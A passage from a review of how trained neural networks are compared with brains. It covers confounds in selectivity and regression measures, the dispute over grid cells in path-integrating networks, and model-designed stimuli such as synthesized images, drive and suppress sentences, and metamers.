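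Claims about single units should also be tested against untrained networks. In image-recognition networks with random weights, researchers have reported some units that respond selectively to faces and others that respond selectively to a certain number of items. Selectivity for faces can arise without training because photographs of faces have a similar layout, so the average face image differs from the average object image in many places. A unit that adds up parts of the image with random weights will therefore usually respond somewhat more to one category than to the other.

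Suppose researchers take the difference between a unit's average responses to faces and to objects, divide it by the spread of its responses within a category, and call the unit face-selective when the result exceeds 1. If this index follows a bell curve across random units, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 23 of every 1,000 units will qualify. These numbers are invented, but with enough random units, some will pass any fixed threshold. Finding a face-selective neuron, even in a newborn animal, is therefore weak evidence that anything optimised it for faces.

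The ablation experiment on faces and objects by Katharina Dobs's team provides evidence beyond selectivity. Chance preferences among random units do not explain why a network that recognises both well should depend on different units for each. The results from untrained networks don't conflict with the team's, because they count against inferring a function from selectivity alone.

### The number of dimensions

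A network whose activity varies in many directions can predict a target well simply because the regression has more directions to combine. Suppose that a set of stimuli varies along 100 independent dimensions, with equal variance along each, and that a neuron responds to a random mixture of them. A model that captures ten of these dimensions, chosen without regard to the neuron, explains 10% of the neuron's variance on average, and one that captures 50 explains 50%. Testing on held-out stimuli doesn't remove this advantage, provided there are enough data to fit the weights.

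Extra dimensions also make it easier to fit noise when there are few data. A layer of GPT2-XL has 1,600 units, while the two experiments in the passage dataset have 384 and 243 sentences. Many sets of weights therefore fit the training sentences perfectly, and the 2021 analysis amounts to choosing the set with the smallest weights, which still fits the noise. GPT2-XL scored higher with ridge regression on contiguous splits.

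For language, the number of dimensions is probably not the main explanation. Schrimpf and colleagues tried random word vectors with as many dimensions as GPT2-XL's, and these predicted less than 15% on average. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2026) still found correlations between language models and brain scans after reducing the number of dimensions. In the study of three languages, the number of dimensions that each layer's activity effectively uses also did not explain which layers matched the brain best.

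These controls mostly test whether a match exists. They are less informative about how models rank, because a modest difference in dimensionality could put one model ahead of another. A comparison between tasks should at least report how many directions each network's activity uses and whether the ranking stays the same when every network has the same number.

### Simple features take up most of the activity

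Two networks may match on the easiest part of what they compute and differ on the rest. *Representation Biases* reviews experiments in which Andrew Lampinen's team trained small networks to compute two properties of the same input. The easy property could be computed from a weighted sum of the inputs, but the hard one required a highly nonlinear computation. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new inputs, but in the last layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one only about 5%.

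RSA was then misleading about what the networks computed. A network that computed both properties looked very similar to one that computed only the easy property and very different from one that computed only the hard property. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard properties looked more like networks trained on easy properties than like each other, although the networks trained on easy properties could not do the hard tasks at all.

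The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early account for more of the network's activity. Training a network on the hard property first narrowed the gap. The gap also arises because networks can often compute a nonlinear function in several ways that regression cannot convert into each other.

The smallest familiar case is exclusive-or, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network can use a separate hidden unit to detect each of the two input patterns that give 1, then add the units' outputs. Another can use one hidden unit to count the active inputs and a second to detect when both are active, then subtract twice the second unit's output from the first's.

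| Inputs | First network's hidden units | Second network's hidden units | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The first network's hidden units cannot distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1), and the second network's cannot distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0). Each network discards a distinction that the other keeps, so no mapping can exactly convert one network's hidden activity into the other's. Although the networks produce the same output in all four cases, regression from the first network's hidden units explains none of the variance of the second network's counting unit and only a third of the variance of its other unit.

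This complicates judging a model against how well one animal predicts another. If animals compute a hard feature in different ways, that feature adds little to the consistency between them, so a model could reach the same consistency with the easy features alone. *Representation Biases* suggests that easy features might also explain why so many different vision models get similar brain scores. That is plausible and fits the finding that a few universal dimensions produce most of the match in vision. But nobody has shown that brains favour easy features to the same degree as these networks.

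Changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Soft matching also relies on correlations, which large signals dominate. Giving every direction of activity equal weight would make the hard feature count for more, but it would also magnify directions that contain only noise. Ablation can confirm that a feature matters, but researchers usually ablate features they have already found, often by looking for large signals. The paper's advice is to describe the behaviour as completely as possible and check that the known features account for all of it. In Lampinen's networks, this check would quickly show that the easy feature could not produce the hard answers.

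### When the recordings blur or omit the mechanism

Brains and artificial networks also differ in what researchers can measure. A language model gives a separate response to every word or part of a word, but a brain scanner measures a slow change in blood flow, so one brain response may cover a whole sentence. Researchers therefore have to combine the model's responses by taking the response to the last word, the average or the sum.

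This choice alone affected which models looked most like the brain. In the passage dataset with contiguous splits, models that see only earlier words beat models that see words on both sides in 51.1% of comparisons when Hadidi and colleagues used the last word's response. With the average or the sum, fewer than 10% of comparisons showed a significant advantage. A model that reads in one direction has to gather information about the sentence by its last word, while a model that reads both ways can spread it over all the words. Using the last word's response therefore favoured models that read in one direction, for a reason unrelated to the brain data.

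Scanners also pool the responses of many neurons into each voxel. If half of 1,000 neurons respond only to nouns and half only to verbs, each with a response of 1, the total is 500 for either kind of word. Another 1,000 neurons that all respond to both kinds with a response of 0.5 give the same total. Only the first population distinguishes nouns from verbs, but a voxel containing either population would give the same signal. A high score on scanner data can therefore hide a difference that single-neuron recordings would reveal.

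Single-neuron recordings can make two similar mechanisms look less alike than they are. Neurons communicate in brief pulses, or spikes, while units in most artificial networks send continuous numbers. Researchers usually average a neuron's spikes over repeated trials to get a firing rate, which loses any information in the timing of the spikes. Thobani and colleagues compare a unit's output to this average rate, and its summed input to the average voltage change that incoming signals cause in a neuron. In their simulated animals, the summed inputs matched better across copies than the outputs did, but the corresponding voltages are hard to measure in a brain.

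Differences in experience can have a similar effect. According to *Linguistics and human brain*, language models learn mostly from standard written text, with little speech or dialect, and most brain studies have people read or listen without taking part in a conversation. A poor match could then reflect the wrong training material instead of the wrong task. To make the comparison fairer, some researchers have trained models on about as many words as a child hears. Such a model scored well on the passage dataset with shuffled splits. But OASM, which takes no text as input, does about as well on that test as fully trained GPT2-XL, so the score is weak evidence about how children learn language.

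Partial recording can be worse, because it can lead researchers to the wrong mechanism while every prediction looks good. Suppose that a hidden neuron retains 90% of its activity from one step to the next and also receives random input, while a recorded neuron simply copies what the hidden neuron did one step earlier:

hidden(*t* + 1) = 0.9 × hidden(*t*) + input(*t*)

recorded(*t* + 1) = hidden(*t*)

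The recorded neuron has no memory of its own. But its activity at one step has a correlation of 0.9 with its activity at the next, because it copies a neuron that changes slowly. A researcher who fits a model to the recorded neuron alone will find

recorded(*t* + 1) ≈ 0.9 × recorded(*t*)

and conclude that the neuron sustains its own activity. The fitted model predicts 81% of the variance one step ahead. If the researcher then compares it with networks trained on a memory task, a network whose units sustain themselves will match it very well, even though the recorded neuron works differently. More recordings of the same neuron would only make the wrong number more precise. Silencing it for one step would expose the error, because its activity would return at the next step from a neuron that the model leaves out.

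## Grid cells in networks trained to track position

Several groups have trained networks to track position and found units that resemble grid cells. They disagree about whether the task or the researchers' other choices produced those units.

### The cells and the computation

A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that sends signals to the hippocampus. It fires whenever the animal reaches one of many points that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Each point has six nearest neighbours, so researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Place cells in the hippocampus fire at one location or at a few irregularly spaced ones.

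Grid cells come in modules. Within a module, the cells' lattices have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to each other, so together they cover the floor. A rat has a handful of modules, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Conjunctive cells have the lattice of a module but fire at its points only when the animal is heading in a particular direction.

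Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements, as a person might when crossing a dark room. Modules make this easy. For example, two modules, one with three cells and the other with four, can represent 12 positions along a corridor. The positions and the cells in each module are numbered from 0, and one cell per module is active at a time. At position 7, cell 1 of the first module and cell 3 of the second are active, because these are the remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. A step to the right activates the next cell in each module, returning to cell 0 after the last. This gives cells 2 and 0, the code for position 8. The same rule applies everywhere in the corridor, and the seven cells represent as many positions as 12 place cells would.

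In the most successful hand-designed model, a continuous attractor network, conjunctive cells update the estimate of position as the animal moves. Each grid cell excites conjunctive cells with the same lattice, which in turn excite grid cells whose lattices are shifted in the direction of movement. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence for this model. Connections estimated from spike timing match the shifted pattern. Removing one type of receptor from the brain region that contains grid cells disrupted those cells and impaired path integration, but left other spatial cells intact.

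There is therefore good evidence that grid cells help with path integration, even without trained networks. The networks are relevant to the stronger claim that brains have grid cells *because* they path-integrate.

### Three networks and their outputs

In 2018 two groups reported grid-like units in networks trained to estimate an animal's position from its simulated velocity. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained ordinary recurrent networks to output the position as two coordinates. Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells. Its grid-like units were in a layer between the recurrent units and the output. This layer was trained with dropout, which silences units at random during training.

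*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) reported two faults in the network from Banino's team. Its units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise did, and their activity usually froze when the simulated animal walked beyond the training arena. Sorscher and colleagues used a simpler recurrent network with ReLU units, which prevented negative activity and produced much more regular hexagons. They also penalised large weights, which allowed the network to keep tracking position outside the arena.

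| Study | Required output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | Two coordinates | Grids, often square, and bands |
| Banino and colleagues | Place cells with a single smooth bump | Irregular, roughly hexagonal |
| Sorscher and colleagues | Place cells with a bump and an inhibitory surround | Regular hexagonal grids |

The networks differ in their outputs as well as their results. To separate the causes, Sorscher and colleagues trained three kinds of network while varying the target, the place-cell activity that the network had to produce. When the target had broad bumps of activity and no surround, all three developed square grids. With a surround, they developed irregular patterns, and when the researchers also ruled out negative values, they developed hexagonal grids. One of the three was a single-layer network that received place-cell activity as input and did no path integration,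 which is a reason to doubt that path integration was responsible for the hexagonal grids.

### Why the shape of the target matters

*A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2019) had earlier proposed an explanation based on pattern formation. Any map of where a unit fires can be written as a sum of waves across the floor, each with its own direction and wavelength. A network that must reproduce many target maps with little activity does best by using the waves that are strongest in those targets.

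The target with an inhibitory surround is a difference of Gaussians, which is a narrow bell-shaped bump minus a wider one. At distance *r* from the centre of the place field, its value is

target(*r*) = *a* exp(−*r*²/2*σ*²) − *b* exp(−*r*²/2*τ*²)

where *σ* is the width of the bump, *τ* is the width of the surround, and *a* and *b* are their heights. On a flat floor, apart from a constant factor, the amount of this shape made up of waves with spatial frequency *k* is

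*F*(*k*) = *aσ*² exp(−*σ*²*k*²/2) − *bτ*² exp(−*τ*²*k*²/2)

A high *k* means closely spaced waves, and *k* = 0 means a uniform level. The narrow bump contains few waves much shorter than its own width, and subtracting the wide bump can cancel the longest ones. The difference is strongest at one intermediate frequency.

Whether this happens depends on the heights. The network learns from the correlations between the targets at different positions, and each wave's strength in those correlations is *F*(*k*)². The table gives this strength for a surround twice as wide as the bump, with *a* and *σ* set to 1.

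| Target | Strength with no pattern (*k* = 0) | Strongest patterned wave |
|---|---|---|
| Single bump | 1 | No separate peak |
| Bump and surround of equal height | 9 | 0.09 |
| Bump and surround of equal volume | 0 | 0.22 |

Only the target with equal volumes favours a pattern over uniform activity. Its favoured wavelength is about 6.5 times the width of the bump, so a bump 12 cm wide gives waves about 78 cm long. The researcher therefore effectively chooses the scale of the grid by choosing the width of the bump.

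The waves can still run in any direction, and many combinations reproduce the targets equally well. Ruling out negative activity narrows the choice. Two equal waves at right angles add up to a square pattern with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. Three waves 60 degrees apart, with their crests aligned, form a hexagonal pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5. The hexagonal pattern therefore has less negative activity, and Sorscher and colleagues proved that a penalty on negative values favours it. When the place fields are wide compared with the room, only a few waves fit, mostly running parallel to the walls, which gives square grids like those Cueva and Wei had found.

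This mathematics does not involve velocity. It explains why networks that have to produce a certain kind of place cell develop hexagonal units, whether or not they also track movement.

### More than 11,000 networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks trained on path integration develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, activation function, learning rule and target. A network passed the task if its error was below 10 cm. It counted as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above 0.8 for hexagonal symmetry.

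Most of the networks solved the task, but few had even one grid-like unit. The exact share would mean little because it depends on which settings the researchers sampled, but they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common. The result is therefore good evidence that path integration has many solutions without grid cells, so the kind of degeneracy found in other recurrent networks occurs here too.

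No grid cells appeared when the target was a pair of coordinates or a single Gaussian bump. They appeared when the target was a "difference of softmaxes", in which each of the two bumps has the same total activity across all the place cells, so their volumes are roughly equal. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, earlier papers had described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but the code for those papers used the softmax version. When Schaeffer's team trained networks on the equal-height target, no grid cells appeared, as expected from the table.

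They then varied the relative heights of the two Gaussians. The theory correctly predicted where grids would not appear, but even in the range where it allowed grids, most networks didn't develop them. In a closer search of that range, one of 1,086 runs produced better grid scores than the softmax target. Two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

Modest changes to the width of the target could also make the grids disappear, and when grids did form, the width determined their spacing. Almost every network had only one spacing, and therefore at most one module, so these networks could not produce the 1.4 ratio between the spacings of modules in the brain.

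Real place cells also differ from all these targets, because their fields vary in size and many cells have more than one field. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target cells several fields and a range of widths, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grid cells. This is probably more damaging to the claim about the brain than the sensitivity to exact settings. Evolution could have found an unusual setting, but these networks failed to form grids when their targets became more like the place cells that real grid cells send signals to.

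The choice of output code changed the hidden units in networks trained to track position, as it did in Zipser's model of area 7a, but in these networks it can also determine whether grid-like units appear at all.

### The reply and the rejoinder

In November 2022, several of the researchers behind the earlier networks replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022). They argued that the new results agreed with their theory, and that "hexagonal grid cells robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, the finding that a target without a surround produces no hexagonal grid cells confirms the theory.

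They have a point. Their work had treated the shape of the target as a cause from the start, and the short description at the front of the 2023 paper calls both non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs essential. But the paper's summary mentions only "simple biologically plausible constraints" and presents hexagonal grids as a result of training for path integration, so a reader could easily conclude that the task mattered more than it did.

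In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) replied that they had always objected to earlier researchers selecting an improbable target that produced grids and then crediting path integration, rather than to tuning itself. They called the unified theory a theory of the waves in the target, and pointed out that the researchers who proposed it had themselves obtained grids in a network with no velocity input.

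The two sides also disagreed about how much the grids depend on the width of the target. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the reply claimed that grids were robust to this width, but showed this only between 11 and 13 cm. Their own tests had covered 8 to 20 cm, using networks of 1,024 units rather than the reply's 4,096. When they tested the wider range again with 4,096 units, the grids were still highly sensitive to width.

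The reply also included code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets. Schaeffer's team found that this depended on a 50% dropout rate and particular learning settings. With less dropout, the lattices disappeared, but the network was no worse at tracking position. They also found that preventing negative activity raised square symmetry scores even more than hexagonal ones, which the theory had not predicted.

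The details of the reply given here come largely from its opponents, so the disagreements about robustness deserve some caution. But the sides largely agree on the main fact, that standard networks produce hexagonal grids when their targets contain the right waves and usually don't otherwise. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) examined the theory's assumptions about place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues cite it as evidence that real place cells are unlikely to have inhibitory surrounds or to cover space as uniformly as the theory requires. Dorrell and Whittington also consider the surround a more serious problem than the need for fine tuning, since the brain could simply use finely tuned settings.

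The dispute also raises a question about linear predictivity. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues had reported that networks of this type predicted recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues wondered how networks with few grid cells could manage this, and suspected that their activity simply varied in more directions. They measured the effective number of directions with the participation ratio:

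PR = (Σ*λ*)² / Σ*λ*²

Each *λ* is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, but if one of the ten has 91% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the ratio is about 1.2.

Across a small set of architectures, those with higher ratios had higher published scores. Schaeffer and colleagues did not consider this correlation strong evidence, though they later noted that other groups had found a similar relationship in macaque vision and human hearing. Even if dimensionality is not the cause, a network can evidently come close to the consistency between mice while lacking the area's best-known feature, a grid code with several modules.

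### What path integration adds

Dorrell and Whittington try to recover the link between grid cells and path integration by looking at more than the hexagonal firing patterns. They begin with efficient coding, the theory that neurons represent something, here position, as accurately as possible with limited resources. In every version they tested, ordinary place cells are the best code if there are enough neurons to cover the space, so the interesting cases are those with too few.

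The best code then depends partly on the decoder. In the corridor example, position 7 is the only one where cell 1 of the first module and cell 3 of the second are both active. A nonlinear decoder can pick out this position by responding to the combination, but a linear decoder cannot, because no weighted sum of the seven cells equals 1 there and 0 at all the other positions. Dorrell and Whittington represent nonlinear decoding with an objective that stops rewarding the separation of two positions once their activity patterns are far enough apart. The code then improves by separating positions that are still easy to confuse, whereas linear objectives keep rewarding differences that are already large.

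They add path integration by requiring that

*g*(*x* + Δ*x*) = *W*(Δ*x*) *g*(*x*)

where *g*(*x*) is the activity at position *x* and *W*(Δ*x*) is a matrix for the step Δ*x*. The same matrix has to work from every starting position. In all cases, activity cannot be negative and its overall size is fixed. With few neurons, the best codes are as follows.

| Decoding objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
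|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregularly placed fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Efficient coding alone fails to explain grid modules because a module is a wasteful code for position. All its cells have the same lattice apart from a shift, so if one cell can't distinguish two places, no cell in the module can. Rotating some of the lattices would usually remove some of these ambiguities, but it would also break the simple rule for updating position after a step. The shared orientation therefore makes sense for path integration and is hard to explain without it.

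Trained models seem to follow this pattern. Models optimised for place cells with a surround, but without path integration, can develop hexagonal cells whose orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed in a brain. Adding path integration aligns the orientations. Dorrell and Whittington report the same change in models whose coding objective instead makes small distances between activity patterns match distances on the floor.

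This is much closer to the comparison the likelihood argument requires, because the task changes while the coding objective stays the same. Hexagonal units are weak evidence of optimisation for path integration, since networks not trained on that task develop them too. A module with a common orientation is better evidence.

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are an accurate, biologically plausible code for position that a nonlinear decoder can read and that supports path integration. The critics, Schaeffer and colleagues, had made a similar proposal in 2022, combining path integration with non-negative activity, a very large coding range and resistance to errors. There is less consensus about multiple modules. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models, their own and one from Schaeffer's group, in which several modules emerge as the best solution without being built in.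 Both use the nonlinear objective that Dorrell and Whittington's team proposed.

Both models also use a separate matrix for each movement, so they don't specify which neurons combine position with velocity and cannot explain conjunctive cells. No model yet produces hexagonal lattices, aligned modules, several spacings and conjunctive cells together.

### Tracking position without the grid cells

Standard recurrent networks have to combine velocity with position inside their own units, so researchers can examine how they do it. Sorscher and colleagues found similarities between their network and the hand-designed models. The network's stable patterns of activity lay roughly on a torus, as they do for grid cells in the brain. After arranging the units by the positions of their lattices and averaging the connections, the researchers found that units excited their close neighbours and inhibited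 those further away. The outgoing connections of single units showed very little of this structure.

That analysis concerns how a network holds a position while the animal stands still, but the network seems to update the position by a different mechanism. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies of standard trained networks that found band cells, units whose firing fields form parallel stripes across the floor. These cells appeared to do the path integration, and the networks could track position without their grid cells.

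In 2025, Tianhao Chu and colleagues proposed that the networks split movement across the floor into movement along two directions. For each direction, a group of units tracks position on a ring, and because these units follow only one direction, their firing fields form stripes. The target then favours waves of a certain length, and the network combines the stripes into aligned grid cells. In these networks, the grid cells result from the computation but don't carry it out.

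In the accepted account of the brain, grid cells and conjunctive cells themselves update the position estimate. Disrupting grid cells in animals impairs path integration, but the trained networks can still path-integrate without theirs. The networks and the brain perform the same task, and both have grid cells and a torus of stable states, but they apparently use different mechanisms. Ablation reveals this difference, which would not show up in a comparison of firing maps alone. A researcher who had used such a network to infer what grid cells do in the brain would probably have reached the wrong answer.

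### A model with no place-cell targets

Much of the dispute comes from requiring networks to output place cells that a researcher designed. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*. Their network receives its speed, how far it has turned, and a noisy, partly hidden sensory observation, and has to predict the next full observation. Nearby places give similar observations, but neither the input nor the target contains coordinates or place cells.

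The network has 2,048 units, half of which receive outside input while the rest receive signals only from other units. Each unit obeys Dale's law, so its outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. After training, the researchers counted 58 grid-like and 307 place-like units. Most of the grid-like units were in the half without outside input.

The number of place-like units varied much less across ten random seeds, averaging 299 with a standard deviation of 5, compared with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 19 for the grid-like units. Units counted as grid-like if their grid score passed 0.3, far below the 0.8 that Schaeffer's team required. To map how grids varied over 1,000 training configurations, Wang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.1, which would raise the count in the main network from 58 to 542. With a threshold that low, it is important to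 know how many units would pass in smoothed noise, the comparison that had undermined the network from Banino's team.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time. Without Dale's law, only three grid-like units remained among those with no outside input. When each unit could learn a constant offset to its activity, which the researchers thought would let the network bypass inhibitory feedback, no unit met the criterion. Place-like units still appeared. The hexagons therefore seem to depend on how inhibition works in the circuit, so this model still has the sensitivity to design choices that Schaeffer's team objected to. The choices are at least easier to defend, since real neurons generally either excite or inhibit others.

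Grid-like units also appeared when the network received no motion signal. This does not rule out the path-integration account, because successive observations change smoothly as the simulated animal moves, and the network could have inferred the movement from them. A better test would withhold the observations for a while, supply only the motion signal, and check whether the network still tracks the animal's position. Silencing the grid-like units during that period would show whether the tracking depends on them.

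The model reproduces several findings from animals. Place-like units develop before grid-like ones, as in young rats, and the grids break up when a maze divides the arena into narrow corridors. But the model produces only one grid module. On Dorrell and Whittington's analysis, this would be expected from an objective that does not reward a combined code. Wang and colleagues suggest that more layers or pressure for greater efficiency might produce other modules.

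## New experiments designed from the models

Neuroscientists knew what grid cells looked like before anyone trained a network to track position, so modellers could keep adjusting their networks until hexagonal firing patterns appeared. Most comparisons between networks and brains share this weakness to some degree, because when the recordings already exist, researchers can choose the layer, the mapping and the measure after seeing how well each one does.

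If researchers use a model to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run, they can't adjust the model or the comparison to fit that result beforehand. They can also replace ordinary photographs, which many different networks handle about equally well, with stimuli on which a wrong model would probably fail. The choice of stimuli matters at least as much as making the prediction before the experiment.

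Suppose a researcher has recorded a neuron's responses to 640 images and predicts that a new image will produce a stronger response than any of them. If the new image were just another of the same kind, the chance of success would be 1 in 641. Success would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, though a rival model might have suggested an equally effective image.

### Images that push neurons beyond their usual range

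Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, made images of this kind for sites in area V4 of monkey visual cortex. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, a later study that reuses the recordings, reports that three macaques saw 640 grey-scale images of objects against unrelated backgrounds, as well as the synthetic images. Each image appeared 31 to 51 times, and the later study averaged the responses.

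Bashivan and colleagues built a model of each site from the internal activity of AlexNet, the image-recognition network. The model gives a predicted firing rate *r*(*x*) for any image *x*. Because a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the prediction, it can improve an image step by step:

new *x* = *x* + *η* ∇*r*(*x*)

Here ∇*r*(*x*) lists the effect of each pixel on the predicted rate, and *η* sets the step size. The network's weights stay fixed while the image changes.

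Some images were meant to make one site fire as much as possible. Others were meant to raise one site's activity while keeping activity at other sites low, which is harder when the sites respond to overlapping parts of the visual field. The images pushed sites beyond the firing rates that ordinary images produced. They also gave the researchers some independent control over such overlapping sites, though Bashivan and colleagues describe the method as "not yet perfect".

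This is a demanding test because the procedure exaggerates whatever the prediction depends on. If the model relied on a feature that doesn't affect the neurons, the procedure would strengthen that feature and the neurons would not respond. Successful control is therefore good evidence that the features driving the prediction also drive the neurons, but much weaker evidence about what V4 was optimised for. To test that, researchers would have to synthesise images with networks trained on other tasks and check whether those images control V4 less well.

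A newer design searches for images using a neuron's recorded responses instead of a predictive model of the neuron. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* applied it to neurons in macaque V1, V4 and posterior IT. An image generator produced a batch of images, each shown for 100 milliseconds. The chosen unit's firing rate was the image's score, and an optimiser used the scores to determine the next batch. The researchers ran two searches in parallel for each unit, using generators that produce different kinds of image.

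Such a search could also show that a model is missing something, if it found an image that drove a neuron much harder than the model's best image. The search can only find images that its generator can make, which is a good reason to use two.

Researchers can also test what a neuron responds to least. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that for some V4 neurons, the least activating images share features, such as particular contours, textures or combinations of colours. A good model of such a neuron should predict both what excites it and what suppresses it.

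### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, tried both to increase and to decrease activity in people's language areas. Five participants read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a brain scanner. The researchers averaged the activity across the language areas of the left hemisphere to get one number per sentence, then fitted a ridge regression to predict these numbers from layer 22 of GPT2-XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated at 0.38 with the recorded responses, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

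Tuckute and colleagues then used the fitted model to rank about 1.8 million sentences from large collections of text. They took 250 that should produce a very strong response ("drive" sentences) and 250 that should produce a very weak one ("suppress" sentences). One drive sentence was "Turin loves me not, nor will," and a typical suppress sentence was "We were sitting on the couch."

New participants read the chosen sentences. The table gives the change in response relative to ordinary sentences.

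| Experiment | Participants | Drive sentences | Suppress sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences of all kinds mixed together | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Sentences grouped by kind | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |

In both experiments the effects went in the predicted direction, but their size depended heavily on the design. The prediction about new sentences in new people also avoided the problem of shuffled splits, because the model had no neighbouring responses from the same person to use.

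The researchers also tried altering random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response, instead of searching for existing sentences. This method was less successful. It raised activity by 57% in two participants but failed to suppress it. Many of the altered sentences resembled lists of words, which were absent from the data used to fit the model.

The model also predicted responses to single sentences less accurately than the averages might suggest. Across all 1,500 sentences in the mixed experiment, predicted and recorded responses correlated at 0.43. A perfect model reached only 0.62 in a simulation that added realistic differences between people to the predictions. For the 1,000 ordinary sentences alone, the model's correlation was 0.30 and the simulated perfect model's was 0.39.

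To find out what the language network was responding to, Tuckute and colleagues collected ratings of the sentences from 3,600 people and used GPT2-XL to estimate how probable each sentence was. Less probable sentences produced stronger responses, with a correlation of −0.30 between log probability and activity for the ordinary sentences. People's ratings of how common a sentence was correlated more strongly with activity, at −0.41. These correlations use the average response of ten participants, so they aren't directly comparable with the model's 0.30, which comes from three participants. Still, they suggest that the sentences chosen with the model may have raised or lowered activity largely because they were odd or dull. Choosing new sentences only by how common people rate them would show how much the rest of the model adds.

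Features from BERT-large, a language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it, also predicted responses to held-out sentences well, so the result is not specific to next-word prediction. Tuckute and colleagues showed that a language model contains information that generalises across people and to unusual sentences.

### Stimuli that a model cannot tell apart

Recognition requires ignoring some differences. People recognise a chair from many angles and a word in many voices, and researchers call this insensitivity an invariance. A network that recognises chairs must also have invariances, but they may differ from people's.

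Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with metamers, which are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in some system. To make a model metamer, the researchers record a network's activity *f*(*x₀*) at some stage for a natural image or sound *x₀*. They then start from random noise and adjust it to minimise

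‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x₀*)‖ / ‖*f*(*x₀*)‖

As with image synthesis, the network's weights do not change. Suppose a stage consists of one unit that adds two pixels. The reference image has pixels (3, 4), so the unit's activity is 7. If the search starts from (5, 0), where the activity is 5, it raises both pixels equally and arrives at (6, 1). The unit's activity is now 7 for both images, and later stages that receive only this 7 cannot recover the difference. In a network whose signals run only forwards, an invariance therefore persists once it appears.

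Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the original and its responses to the two matched far more closely than its responses to two random natural stimuli. They then asked people to sort natural images and metamers into 16 categories. If the network were insensitive only to differences that people also ignore, people would give the metamers the same labels as the originals.

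The first experiment used five standard vision networks, which at the time ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on Brain-Score's measure of neural prediction. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals. People's accuracy fell for metamers from later stages and ended near chance, about 6% with 16 categories. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Metamers from two hearing networks showed the same pattern when people had to identify a word from a list of 793.

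The researchers tried several changes to training. Neither learning without labels nor training on images designed to make the network rely less on texture solved the problem. Adversarial training helped in both vision and hearing. In this procedure, a program searches for tiny changes to each stimulus that would make the network misclassify it, and the network learns to classify the altered stimuli correctly. Random changes of the same size didn't produce the same benefit. People still recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks less well than natural stimuli.

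Robustness to adversarial changes alone also doesn't seem to explain the benefit. Feather and colleagues compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were equally robust to such changes. One smoothed its signals before reducing their resolution, and the other had a first stage modelled on V1. People recognised the metamers of the smoothing version considerably better, although the V1 version would seem more similar to the brain.

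Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of a standard network. Across stages and networks, other networks' recognition of the metamers closely tracked people's. Much of what each network ignored was therefore peculiar to it and not required by the task. Networks can agree on ordinary photographs while discarding different information, so such agreement is limited evidence of convergence.

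People might have peculiar invariances of their own, and if so, the finding would not distinguish brains from networks. Feather and colleagues could not test this directly, because their method requires access to every connection. They reply that a recognition system need not have these invariances, since changes to training and architecture greatly reduced them in networks. That is true, but human brains could still have them. *MAME* describes one way around the lack of access, a search for metamers that uses people's perceptual judgements as feedback.

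A poor model can pass the metamer test. A system that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamer for an image would be the image itself. Failing is more informative, but the brain may still have the representation in question. For instance, people use time-averaged statistics of sounds, yet they cannot recognise speech metamers that preserve only such statistics, which shows that those statistics are not sufficient for recognising words.

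### How a model can control neurons and still fail

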